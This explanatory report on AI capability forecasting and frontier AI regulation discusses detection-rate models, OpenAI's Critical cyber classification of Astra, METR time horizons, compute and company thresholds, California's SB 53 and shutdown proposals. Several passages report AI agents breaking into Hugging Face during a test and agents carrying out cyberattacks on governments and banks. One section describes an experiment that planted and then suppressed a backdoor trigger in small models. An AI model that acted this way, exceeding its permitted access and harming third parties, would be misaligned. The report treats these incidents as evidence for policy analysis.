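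Finally, forecasters have to track everything that makes models more capable, including compute, data, model design, algorithms and training methods. Barnett and Thiergart consider this one of the more achievable requirements if developers are required to report these inputs honestly. An auditor could compare the reports with the company's training records. The method fails when a new input becomes important before anyone measures it, as reinforcement learning did for reasoning models. AI systems that speed up AI research may be the next such input. METR tried to measure their effect at Anthropic, but the company removed much of the detail before publication. According to ETV Bharat, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that this made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could help others go faster.

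Even if all these assumptions hold, the developer can test only for dangers it has thought of, and it needs an accurate way to forecast from today's results. Barnett and Thiergart propose that developers publish their assumptions with a justification for each, that outside experts review them, and that development halt where the justification is inadequate. Since they consider several of the assumptions impossible to justify at present, that rule would stop most frontier work. But a regulator could require the list and the review without the automatic halt, and would then at least know which assumptions a company relies on when it says its AI is safe. Anthropic has a limited form of review. It says that since April 2026 the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which oversees the company, can request an outside review of the company's Risk Reports.

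### A mathematical model of missed warnings

*Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2024) models the problem by placing all dangers on a single scale from 0 to 10. An AI system's true level of danger, $y_t$, rises over time, but testers see only $\hat{y}$, the highest level their tests have detected. The detection rate, $r(y)$, represents the quality of the tests at each level and is higher where testers have more good tests.

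The estimate ends up at or below some level $y$ only if every test between $y$ and the true level misses. The chance of that is

$$P(\hat{y} \leq y) = \exp\left(-\int_{y}^{y_t} r(u)\,du\right)$$

The integral adds up the detection rate over the levels between $y$ and the system's current level. Testers are less likely to miss the system's progress entirely if they test more at those levels or if the system is further above $y$. If $y$ is the danger threshold $y^*$, the formula gives the chance that testers have not yet noticed the system crossing it.

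The two measures of failure are bias and lag. Bias is the gap between the average estimate and the true level. The researchers assume that tests raise no false alarms, so the estimate can never be too high. With a constant detection rate $k$, the average gap settles at about $1/k$. Lag is how far past the threshold the system gets before a test detects that it has crossed.

In the paper's examples, the threshold is at level 5. The researchers compare good tests, which correspond to a detection rate of 2, with weak tests at a quarter of that rate:

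| Where the testing effort goes | Good tests: crossing never noticed | Good tests: average lag | Weak tests: crossing never noticed | Weak tests: average lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal effort at every level | Almost 0% | 0.5 levels | 8% | 1.5 levels |
| Little testing above level 6 | 9% | Just under 0.5 | 41% | 1.3 |

The lag for weak tests is shorter in the second row even though the testing is worse. The lag includes only crossings that testers eventually notice, and they now notice few of the late ones. A regulator who looked only at how quickly past warnings arrived could therefore think the testing was improving when it was getting worse.

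The lack of good tests above level 6 also leads to underestimates of danger. For a system at level 10, the formula gives an average estimate of 9.5 with good tests at every level, but about 6.4 without good tests above level 6. A system at the top of the scale would therefore appear only slightly past the threshold. If the threshold is in the poorly tested range, the chance of never detecting that a system has crossed it exceeds 80%, even with good tests at lower levels.

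Bova and colleagues also argue that testers who concentrate on the highest levels of danger and neglect the lower ones will not see the danger growing. They may still detect when a system crosses a threshold, but later. Governments and companies then have no time to prepare, and if the threshold is too high, harm may occur before a system reaches it. The researchers therefore recommend dividing a fixed budget between tests near the current frontier and tests for more severe dangers.

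A company under competitive pressure to release first tends to invest less in new tests and allow less time to run them. At first little seems to change, because its earlier tests still cover its current systems, and the bias may even shrink. Once its systems exceed what those tests cover, the bias rises suddenly. In the paper's simulation, this happens just past the threshold, after a period in which the danger had seemed well understood. Larger jumps between systems make the surprise worse, because testers have fewer chances to observe how danger grows with capability.

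A tester who starts late must build the same tests in less time, which requires more money each month. The tester also has fewer past results to show how fast the danger is rising, and so is more likely to build tests for the wrong level of danger.

These results show the direction of the errors, but the sizes are only illustrative because Bova and colleagues chose the numbers to make the mechanism clear. They found it hard to estimate detection rates from real tests by METR and Apollo Research. Real dangers also can't be measured on a single scale, since a system may be advanced in computer security and weak in biology.

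### OpenAI's path from High to Critical

OpenAI's cyber classifications in 2026 were a practical test of the method. In February, the company released the first model it treated as High. Less than seven months later, it classified GPT-6 Astra as Critical.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| February | OpenAI releases its first model treated as High in cybersecurity |
| July | OpenAI agents break into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cyber test |
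| 7 August | OpenAI announces that it cannot rule out that Astra is Critical, and pauses internal work with Astra that doesn't meet stricter controls |
| 18 August | OpenAI reports a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release; its largest planned run remains on hold |
| 28 August | OpenAI restarts the large run |
| 1 September | OpenAI classifies Astra as Critical |

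According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), a model is Critical if it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected, critical systems and build working exploits for them without human help. It is also Critical if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on well-protected targets from a general instruction.

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes the evidence for the company's decision. Experts tested Astra on a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. In the browser, Astra built a chain of exploits that escaped the sandbox and ran commands on the computer when someone opened a file. In the operating system, it combined several flaws to give an ordinary user's account full control. This is strong evidence of skill, but the threshold refers to "many" critical systems. How many are enough is a matter of judgement, so different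 experts might have classified Astra earlier or later.

The warning came early enough for OpenAI to delay Astra's release and strengthen its safeguards. On a set of jailbreak tests, Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden cyber requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. But the warning came too late for Astra's development. OpenAI was already training and using Astra internally when it made its August announcement, and it had to pause work because the controls were not ready. Eleven days later, many tasks were still on hold while staff moved them to more secure systems, according to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). If the High classification in February was meant to give OpenAI time to prepare, six months was not enough to secure its research environment.

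The Hugging Face incident points to a different weakness, which is that systems below the highest threshold can cause serious harm, as Bova and colleagues had warned. Astra was not involved, and OpenAI had not classified any model as Critical at the time. OpenAI believes that the safeguards on its released products would have prevented the break-in, but the agents were running in a test environment, and the company's monitoring did not then cover every training run and test in which models used tools.

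OpenAI has since changed when it checks its models. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes one safety review before a model moves from research to internal use and another before it reaches customers. The company now trains frontier models without live internet access. These controls apply earlier in a model's life, so they depend less on forecasting when a model will reach the next threshold.

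### When models outgrow the tests

Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of building exploits from known flaws, so the test could not measure how much more Astra could do. OpenAI also suspected contamination, so it built a new version from 20 serious, more recently disclosed flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. During this test, Astra found and used two previously unknown flaws. This was the most alarming result, but the score was not designed to record it because the test was meant to measure work on known flaws.

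METR's time horizons have the same problem. METR fits a curve to how a model's success rate falls as tasks get longer, and usually reports the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. If the model still succeeds at most of the longest tasks, that length is beyond the range of the data. In May 2026 METR put the time horizon of an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at at least 16 hours, and warned that figures above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks. In June it described its figures for GPT-5.6 Sol as not robust.

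Suppose a test suite had eight tasks longer than 16 hours. A model that solved five of them would score above 50% and one that solved three would score below, so two tasks would decide whether the estimated horizon was longer or shorter than those tasks. If one task were faulty, the difference could come down to a single task. A regulator with a threshold of, say, 40 hours would learn almost nothing from the result.

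The same model's horizon at an 80% success rate, about 3 hours, is easier to measure because it lies well within the range of task lengths. But it is less relevant to attacks that a criminal can easily repeat, since someone who can try ten times may not mind if a model fails half the time.

Adding longer tasks would let the suite measure more capable systems, but these tasks are slow to build because people have to attempt them to establish how long they take. Timing a task that takes a skilled person two weeks takes about ten times as much work as timing a one-day task. If horizons double every few months, test builders have to prepare for abilities several doublings ahead or accept that the suite will be too easy soon after they finish it.

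### Classification as a precaution

When tests can no longer measure a model's limits, its developer still has to decide how to treat it. An ordinary threshold treats a model as safe until tests show that it has the dangerous ability, while a precautionary classification treats it as dangerous once the evidence against the ability becomes too weak. Several companies used precautionary classifications for biological weapons in 2025. OpenAI did the same with Astra on 7 August, when it strengthened its controls 25 days before it concluded that the model was Critical.

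The phrase "cannot rule out" needs a standard for how much doubt justifies action. Barnett and Thiergart argue that tests can establish only a lower bound on a model's abilities, because better elicitation may always reveal more. If so, nobody can rule out a dangerous ability in any reasonably general model, and taking the phrase literally would require the strictest safeguards for every such model. OpenAI applied the phrase to Astra because the model had done very well in early tests, not because of theoretical doubt. It did not publish how probable a dangerous ability must be before it acts, so outsiders cannot check whether it would treat the next model the same way.

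Zinner (2026) reports in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that Anthropic told the US securities regulator on 10 November that it had met its threshold for AI assistance that doubles the pace at which AI capabilities improve. The company based this decision on its forecast of future models and its overall rate of progress, rather than on observations of current models. A day earlier, it had judged in its test report on Claude Mythos 5.2 that this model did not meet the threshold, though with some uncertainty. Zinner points out that both statements can be true, since the test report is about a single model and the statement to the regulator is about where the company's research is heading.

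A decision based on expected models gives the company more time to prepare than waiting for a test result. It also avoids a problem specific to this threshold: a doubling in the pace of research is visible only after the faster progress has happened. However, outsiders have less to examine than in Astra's case. They can repeat an exploit test if they get access to the model, but a forecast about unreleased models rests on internal data that Anthropic mostly keeps private, though METR's review gave them a partial view. To allow such a forecast to be corrected, a company could state in advance how fast it expects its models to improve, and what pace over the following months would show that it had declared the threshold met too soon.

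## What wrong predictions cost and how rules can allow for them

### When scrutiny is worth its cost

A developer that cannot rule out a dangerous ability still has to decide whether its doubt is large enough to act on. That depends on the action. Scrutiny is worth its cost if

$$p \times H > C$$

Here $p$ is the probability that the model is dangerous, $H$ is the harm that scrutiny would avert if the model is dangerous, and $C$ is the cost of the scrutiny, including losses to people who have to wait for the model. $H$ is usually less than the whole harm, because scrutiny can fail. If a dangerous model would do 1 billion dollars of damage and testers would find the problem in time in half of cases, $H$ is 500 million dollars.

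Dividing $C$ by $H$ gives the lowest probability of danger at which a duty pays for itself. The figures in this table are invented:

| Duty | Cost per model | Harm averted if the model is dangerous | Lowest probability that justifies the duty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Send the regulator a report | $50,000 | $50 million | 0.1% |
| Undergo independent testing | $2 million | $200 million | 1% |
| Delay release by three months | $100 million | $1 billion | 10% |

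On these figures, a regulator could reasonably ask for a report on a model that is almost certainly harmless, but would need substantial evidence before delaying its release.

Nobody can estimate $H$ well for a disaster that has never happened, but this matters less for duties that impose little burden. If every harm figure in the table were 20 times too high, the bar for a report would rise from 0.1% to 2%, which many models might still meet. The bar for a delay would rise from 10% to 200%, so a delay would never be justified.

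### An invented example with 200 models

Suppose developers release 200 models in a year and 5 are dangerous. A filter catches 90% of the dangerous models and wrongly flags 5% of the rest. A second test of the same quality then examines only the flagged models. The fractions are averages over many such years.

| Group | Models | Dangerous models | Share that is dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|
| All models | 200 | 5 | 2.5% |
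| Flagged by the filter | 14.25 | 4.5 | 32% |
| Flagged by both tests | 4.5 | 4.05 | 89% |
| Let through by the filter | 185.75 | 0.5 | 0.3% |

The filter correctly classifies 90% of dangerous models and 95% of harmless ones, but two-thirds of its flags are wrong because harmless models are so much more common. The second test removes nearly all the false alarms and also misses a tenth of the dangerous models that reach it, which brings the total missed to about 1 of the 5.

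At the prices in the first table, testing the 14 flagged models would cost about $29 million and avert $900 million of harm. Testing the other 186 would cost $372 million and avert only $100 million, but reports on them would cost $9 million and avert $25 million.

All this assumes that the two tests make their mistakes independently. If they made exactly the same mistakes, the second test would confirm every flag, right or wrong, and the regulator would still have 14 models on its list. It would miss half a dangerous model on average, fewer than with independent tests, because a second test run only on flagged models can wrongly clear dangerous ones but can't recover any that the first test missed. To recover those, the regulator would have to run the second test on the models the first test didn't flag. An independent test would find nine-tenths of the dangerous models there, but one that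 made the same mistakes as the first would find none.

A blind spot that the 90% estimate did not account for would do more damage. If two of the five dangerous models were specialised biology models that neither test could detect, the two stages together would catch 2.4 of the five instead of 4.05. Training compute and general benchmarks could easily share this blind spot, since both mainly reflect general ability.

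The regulator would also have trouble finding out how good its filter is. A filter that catches 90% of dangerous models will catch all five in 59% of years, but one that catches only 70% will still do so in 17% of years, so catching all five in one year is weak evidence that the filter is good. The second test reveals false alarms, but a missed model looks like a harmless one until it does harm. Testing 20 of the 186 unflagged models at random would find a dangerous one only about 5% of the time. Such checks are still worth some money because they could reveal that a filter is much worse than its designers believe.

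### Who pays for each kind of error

When a safe model is wrongly classed as dangerous, its developer is the first to pay. Maldonado calls the cost of covering too many models a "compliance tax" on developers whose models pose no catastrophic risk. A large company can spread the cost of a lawyer and a testing team over many products, but a start-up with one model cannot. At a December 2026 panel described in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026), Matt Schruers, who heads a trade association of technology companies, made a similar point about conflicting state laws. He expected some services to withdraw from states where compliance became too difficult.

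Developers of open-weight models have fewer ways to reduce the harm from a false alarm. A company that runs its model on its own servers can give vetted customers access while testing continues. Publishing the weights makes the model available to everyone at once, so a three-month hold means three months without any public release. For the same reason, a missed danger does more harm with an open-weight model, and regulators have some grounds for treating the two kinds of release differently.

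Wrong predictions also harm users. Anthropic's customers lost access to two models in June 2026 because of an order that formally covered only foreign nationals, and security workers lose time whenever a safeguard blocks a harmless task.

The harm from a missed danger falls mostly on people who had no part in the decision, such as the patients of a hospital whose network goes down. Courts may make developers pay for some of it. According to Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* (2026), California's attorney general sued OpenAI in November to hold it legally responsible for cyberattacks that its agents carried out. If such suits succeed, developers will have a reason to look for dangers that a threshold does not cover.

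False alarms can also cause misses. If the regulator in the example could test only 10 of the 14 flagged models and chose them at random, about 1.3 of the 4.5 dangerous ones would go untested. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, a paper for the Carnegie Endowment, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) worry that a threshold covering too many models would spread governments' few technical experts thin.

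### Staying just below a line

A threshold gives developers a reason to stop just short of it. In the earlier scaling example, ten times the compute lowered a model's loss by 0.12, and cutting compute by a tenth would raise the loss by less than 0.01. A developer planning a run of 1.1 × 10^26 operations could therefore stay below the American threshold with little effect on its model, but one planning 5 × 10^26 would have to give up four-fifths of its compute. The incentive mainly affects developers planning runs just above the threshold, who are seldom the leaders.

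A developer may not even need to train less to stay below a threshold. Ball and Ramakrishnan list accounting choices that could move a model across it. The count could include or leave out work lost when a training run fails and restarts from a saved copy, or a failed experiment that added nothing to the model. If models eventually keep learning while people use them, it is unclear where training ends. In a harder case, a developer uses a covered model to discover a more efficient design, then trains a new model with that design. The new model's strength comes from the covered one, but its own training stays below the threshold.

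Each of these questions has several sensible answers, and states could choose different ones. Laws with the same threshold could then cover a model in one state and exempt it in another. Regulators who suspected gaming would have to inspect training records, which would place some burden on everyone without directly improving safety.

Developers have less incentive to stay below a threshold if crossing it adds only a small requirement. Few will redesign a training run just to avoid a duty to report. LawAI, a legal research institute that commented on a draft of California's frontier AI report, recommends combining compute thresholds with tiered requirements, exemptions and more than one definition. H.R. 9925, a bill in the US House of Representatives, would set tiered requirements for companies. According to *National AI Rules Should Not Become a Privilege for Incumbents*, an article in the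 opinion newsletter Amuse on X, large developers would need yearly audits of whether they follow their own safety frameworks. Only those with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of spending on AI development over three years would need continuous assessment by a licensed outside body.

### Let compute select and testing decide

Two-stage filtering is the design closest to current practice. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* argued for it in autumn 2024, shortly after Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, an earlier and stricter California bill. Every model above a compute threshold would undergo tests for dangerous capabilities, and only the test results could lead to restrictions. If a whole generation of models proved harmless, the regulator would raise the threshold and wait for the next generation. The article's main argument is that the threshold protects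 start-ups, because without it every new model would need expensive tests that only the largest companies could afford.

The first stage only needs to predict which models are likely enough to be dangerous to justify a test. If it flags a safe model, the main consequence is an unnecessary test. Missing a dangerous model is more serious, because a model that never reaches the second stage never gets tested. The first stage can miss even capable models. For example, Ball and Ramakrishnan think that OpenAI's o1-mini, a small reasoning model from 2024, would almost certainly have fallen outside SB 1047, although it beat many frontier models at programming and maths.

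Transformer had anticipated the problem and suggested counting the compute used in reinforcement learning, or even in answering questions. It also mentioned a clause from versions of SB 1047 that covered any model with capabilities similar to those of models above the threshold, but admitted that this was a fudge. Someone would have to run at least a few quick tests on models below the threshold to find out which were similar. The invented example suggests that quick tests could be worthwhile. Full tests on the unflagged models cost more than they saved in that example, but a test at a twentieth of the price that averted half as much harm would cost $19 million and save $50 million.

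### Rules for companies

Ball and Ramakrishnan propose regulating the companies that develop the most advanced models instead of sorting the models themselves. The law would cover any company whose yearly spending on AI research or on computing passed a certain amount. They estimate that five to ten American firms are at the frontier, and point out that the United States has long regulated banks and insurers at the company level because their products change too fast for product rules.

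Regulating AI companies rather than individual models would remove the need for several predictions. A regulator wouldn't need to know which of a company's models is the dangerous one, or whether the next advance will come from longer training or from more computation per answer. The rules could also cover conduct that no model test would reveal, such as how a company guards its algorithms or watches for sabotage by its own staff. The rules would apply from the start to models used only inside the company.

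The remaining prediction is that danger will come from developers that spend heavily. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of frontier AI laws by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), discusses DeepSeek-R1, which reportedly cost only $6 million to develop, though the earlier work behind it seems to have cost much more. A trigger based on a year's total spending has a better chance of catching such a developer than one based on the final training run. A pending Michigan bill tries this by covering developers that spend both $5 million on computing for the model and $100 million on computing for all their models over the previous year. But a group that downloads an open-weight model, removes its safeguards and retrains it on virology papers might spend only a few thousand dollars. No plausible spending test would catch that group, and a model-based rule would have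 difficulty doing so too.

Most requirements of California's law apply only above both the compute and the revenue threshold, as the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace noted. Combining the two approaches this way increases misses, because a dangerous model is exempt from those requirements if either it or its developer falls below the relevant threshold. Ball and Ramakrishnan would let a company's size alone trigger regulation.

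### Rules that produce evidence

SB 53 deals with uncertainty by making companies disclose what they know. According to National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026), frontier developers must report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. Large developers must also send the state a summary of catastrophic risks from the internal use of their models every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they propose. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which Newsom commissioned after his veto, called the underlying principle "trust but verify".

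Under the decision rule, these duties are justified even when the probability of danger is low, because they impose little burden. They also improve later decisions, because incident reports help officials estimate how often models are dangerous and how much harm they do.

Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* warns that the reporting could become a formality. Large developers have to file their summaries even when nothing has changed, and important ones may go unnoticed unless the state's emergency services office analyses them well. The penalties are also modest, with a maximum fine of $1 million per violation, which is at most 0.2% of yearly revenue for any company large enough to face it.

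A less obvious weakness is that only developers already above the compute threshold have to report incidents. The state will learn which covered models cause trouble, and so whether the threshold covers models that turn out to be safe. But no developer has to report an incident with a model below the threshold, although such incidents would be the best evidence that the threshold misses dangerous models. Requiring incident reports for smaller models, without the other duties, would provide this evidence with little added burden.

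Requirements for outside verification are contested. CSIS recounts that legislators added mandatory outside evaluation to SB 53 in July 2025 and removed it before the final vote, and that a similar clause was dropped from New York's law. Illinois kept its audits, which start in 2028, according to National Law Review's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance*. Auditors that depend on AI companies for work may hesitate to criticise them. Rif Saurous, who works at METR, told a California Senate hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with the companies.

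In November 2026 a panel of experts appointed by Newsom proposed several remedies, according to Jefferson Public Radio. The state would license auditors and could revoke the licence of any that was not independent enough. It might also assign auditors to companies instead of letting them choose. The deadline for reporting critical incidents would drop from 15 days to 48 hours. None of this was law by early December. Wiblin, a podcast host who wants the plan to go further, wrote in *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI* that the legislature would return on 7 December and that the incoming governor, Xavier Becerra, had promised to follow through.

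Licensing carries its own risk of delay. Amuse on X warns that if only a few firms qualify as assessors under the House bill and each appointment takes months, the wait will hold back new companies much as a ban would. The newsletter is partisan, but the bill's sponsors evidently saw the problem too, since the bill requires a yearly review of whether there are enough assessors.

### Small public copies of large models

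In *Position: Require Frontier AI Labs To Release Small "Analog" Models*, Upadhyay, Bandi and colleagues at the AI company Martian propose requiring any company that releases a frontier model to publish a small analog of it within one to three months. The analog would have 0.5% to 5% as many parameters, be trained on the same data, and then be distilled from the large model. Anyone could download its weights to study and test it.

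The researchers estimate that an analog with 8 billion parameters would cost $92,759, about 0.1% of the cost of training the frontier model. Training the analog from scratch accounts for about $70,000, and distillation, safety training and three years of hosting account for the rest. Under the decision rule, a duty this cheap would need very little justification if money were its only cost.

Their case depends on whether findings from small models carry over to large ones. In one experiment, researchers planted a back door in a Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters, so that a trigger made it misbehave. They found an adjustment to the model's internal activity that suppressed the behaviour, then translated it and applied it to a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters and a Llama model with 3 billion. In these larger models, the trigger went from working almost every time to working less than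 5% of the time. A second group transferred similar adjustments from Llama models with 1 and 3 billion parameters to one with 8 billion.

The largest step in these experiments was therefore about eightfold. The law would require analogs at 0.5% to 5% of the original model's size, which is 20 to 200 times smaller and a much larger gap than the experiments tested. The paper also assumes that capabilities grow smoothly and predictably with size, which is true for some tasks but false for many. Analogs could be useful for research into safeguards, but they would be poor evidence about a dangerous ability that only the large model has. They also could not inform the decision to release the large model, because they would appear after its release. The proposal takes its definition of a frontier model from existing laws, so it has the same errors as their definitions.

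### Waiting for a demonstrated ability

Forecasts of when AI will reach a given level change too much for a law to set a date by them. Sarma and colleagues' review of forecasts of artificial general intelligence cites a large survey in which the median date for machines that outperform people at every task was 2047, 13 years sooner than in a survey one year earlier. Rewording a question can also shift the answer by 10 to 15 years.

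They therefore advise governments to use forecasts to prepare scenarios, and to tie action to observable events. One trigger would be an AI system completing software projects of several weeks on its own. Another would be AI systems doing most of the work in more than half of AI research. A government would decide beforehand what to do when a trigger occurs without having to agree on when that will be, just as defence planners prepare for an attack without agreeing on how likely it is.

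Such a trigger may leave too little time to respond, because it goes off after the ability exists and safeguards can take months to build. Ball and Ramakrishnan add that experts still dispute which properties of a model are dangerous and how to measure them, and that these properties are likely to arise during training, when they are hardest to establish. The review's own examples are hard to measure. METR's tasks cannot reliably measure time horizons above 16 hours, let alone several weeks, and only the companies know how much of their research is done by AI systems.

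Sarma and colleagues respond by asking for more frequent monitoring with several indicators at once. They also want AI companies to agree on a common way to record the automation of research, though they recognise that no company wants to go first. California's panel would make part of this compulsory by requiring developers to disclose how much computing power they use to automate AI development.

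### Limiting the damage from a miss

Some measures reduce harm regardless of how a dangerous model got through. If hospitals install security patches within days, attackers do less harm, whether or not they have an undetected dangerous model. Narayanan and Kapoor would put most of the effort into such defences. In the decision rule, better defences reduce $H$. If they halved $H$ in the invented example, the lowest probability that justifies a three-month delay would rise from 10% to 20%, and fewer harmless models would be delayed.

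Relying on defences requires less foresight about what models can do but more about which attacks to expect, since someone has to choose between protecting power grids and screening orders for synthetic DNA. The work also falls to thousands of organisations that get none of the revenue from AI, and many will be slow to do it. A regulator cannot count on defences that are only planned, so $H$ should reflect the defences in place today.

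An emergency shutdown also limits damage when a dangerous system has been wrongly predicted to be safe. SB 1047 had included a shutdown requirement, but CSIS observed that, as of June 2026, none of the newer bills in California, Illinois, Michigan or New York did. Five months later, after cyberattacks by AI agents on governments, banks and private companies, Newsom's panel revived the idea. Under its proposal, according to Jefferson Public Radio, state officials could order an immediate shutdown if a company refused to contain a dangerous system, and developers of large systems would have to demonstrate that they can switch them off. A shutdown order would work only for models on a company's own servers.

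### Revising who is covered

Three American think tanks have examined how the state laws should develop, and they differ on what should be flexible. The American Enterprise Institute wants flexibility in the duties the laws impose. In its October 2026 report, it considers mandatory transparency the right starting point because AI changes faster than detailed rules can follow.

In the Carnegie Endowment's November 2026 study of SB 53, Singer and colleagues also support starting with disclosure, but they stress that California's early decisions about which companies to cover, how detailed their safety frameworks must be and how to sort incident reports will shape its policy for years. They expect the state to need more than SB 53, including a stronger system of outside evaluation and a response to AI systems that automate AI research.

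CSIS pays more attention to the boundary itself and wants thresholds that can rise to 10^27 if models at 10^26 go for months without serious incidents, or fall if efficient small models reach the frontier. It also regards the measures that most laws share as a lowest common denominator.

CSIS contrasts two procedures for single models. The EU's AI Office can directly designate a model below the compute threshold. Under a clause dropped from SB 53, California's attorney general would have reported on dangerous smaller developers and proposed a remedy, but the law would not have covered them until the legislature acted. CSIS finds the Californian procedure slower and more democratic, and suggests that the sponsors of the Michigan bill use it to replace their low spending threshold. It would almost certainly be too slow for a model whose weights are about to become public.

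Moving a threshold also requires knowing who is near it. CSIS relied on Epoch AI's estimates, which in May 2026 put only three models, from xAI and OpenAI, above 10^26 operations and about fifteen between 10^25 and 10^26. None of the three was Anthropic's, yet within weeks the government was restricting two Anthropic models on security grounds. The list was probably incomplete, because companies publish few compute figures. LawAI recommends that a law state its purpose, require periodic reviews, and appoint a body to update the definitions, with access to the information and expertise it needs. That access may be the hardest condition to meet with public estimates alone. Ball and Ramakrishnan, in a 2025 paper, doubt that even expert updates can make a compute threshold work if capability comes increasingly from other sources.

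A federal law could settle these questions, but it could also keep the rules from changing as AI does. In *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain*, a commentary for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) argues that a federal framework should override state laws because a patchwork of rules is costly and confusing. One proposal would override them for three years. Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator from Utah, objected at the December panel that this could prevent states from responding to new risks. Keith reports that he called three years "a lifetime in AI". If efficiency triples each year, as in the earlier table, an ability that takes 10^26 operations when such a law passes would take about 4 × 10^24 when it expires.
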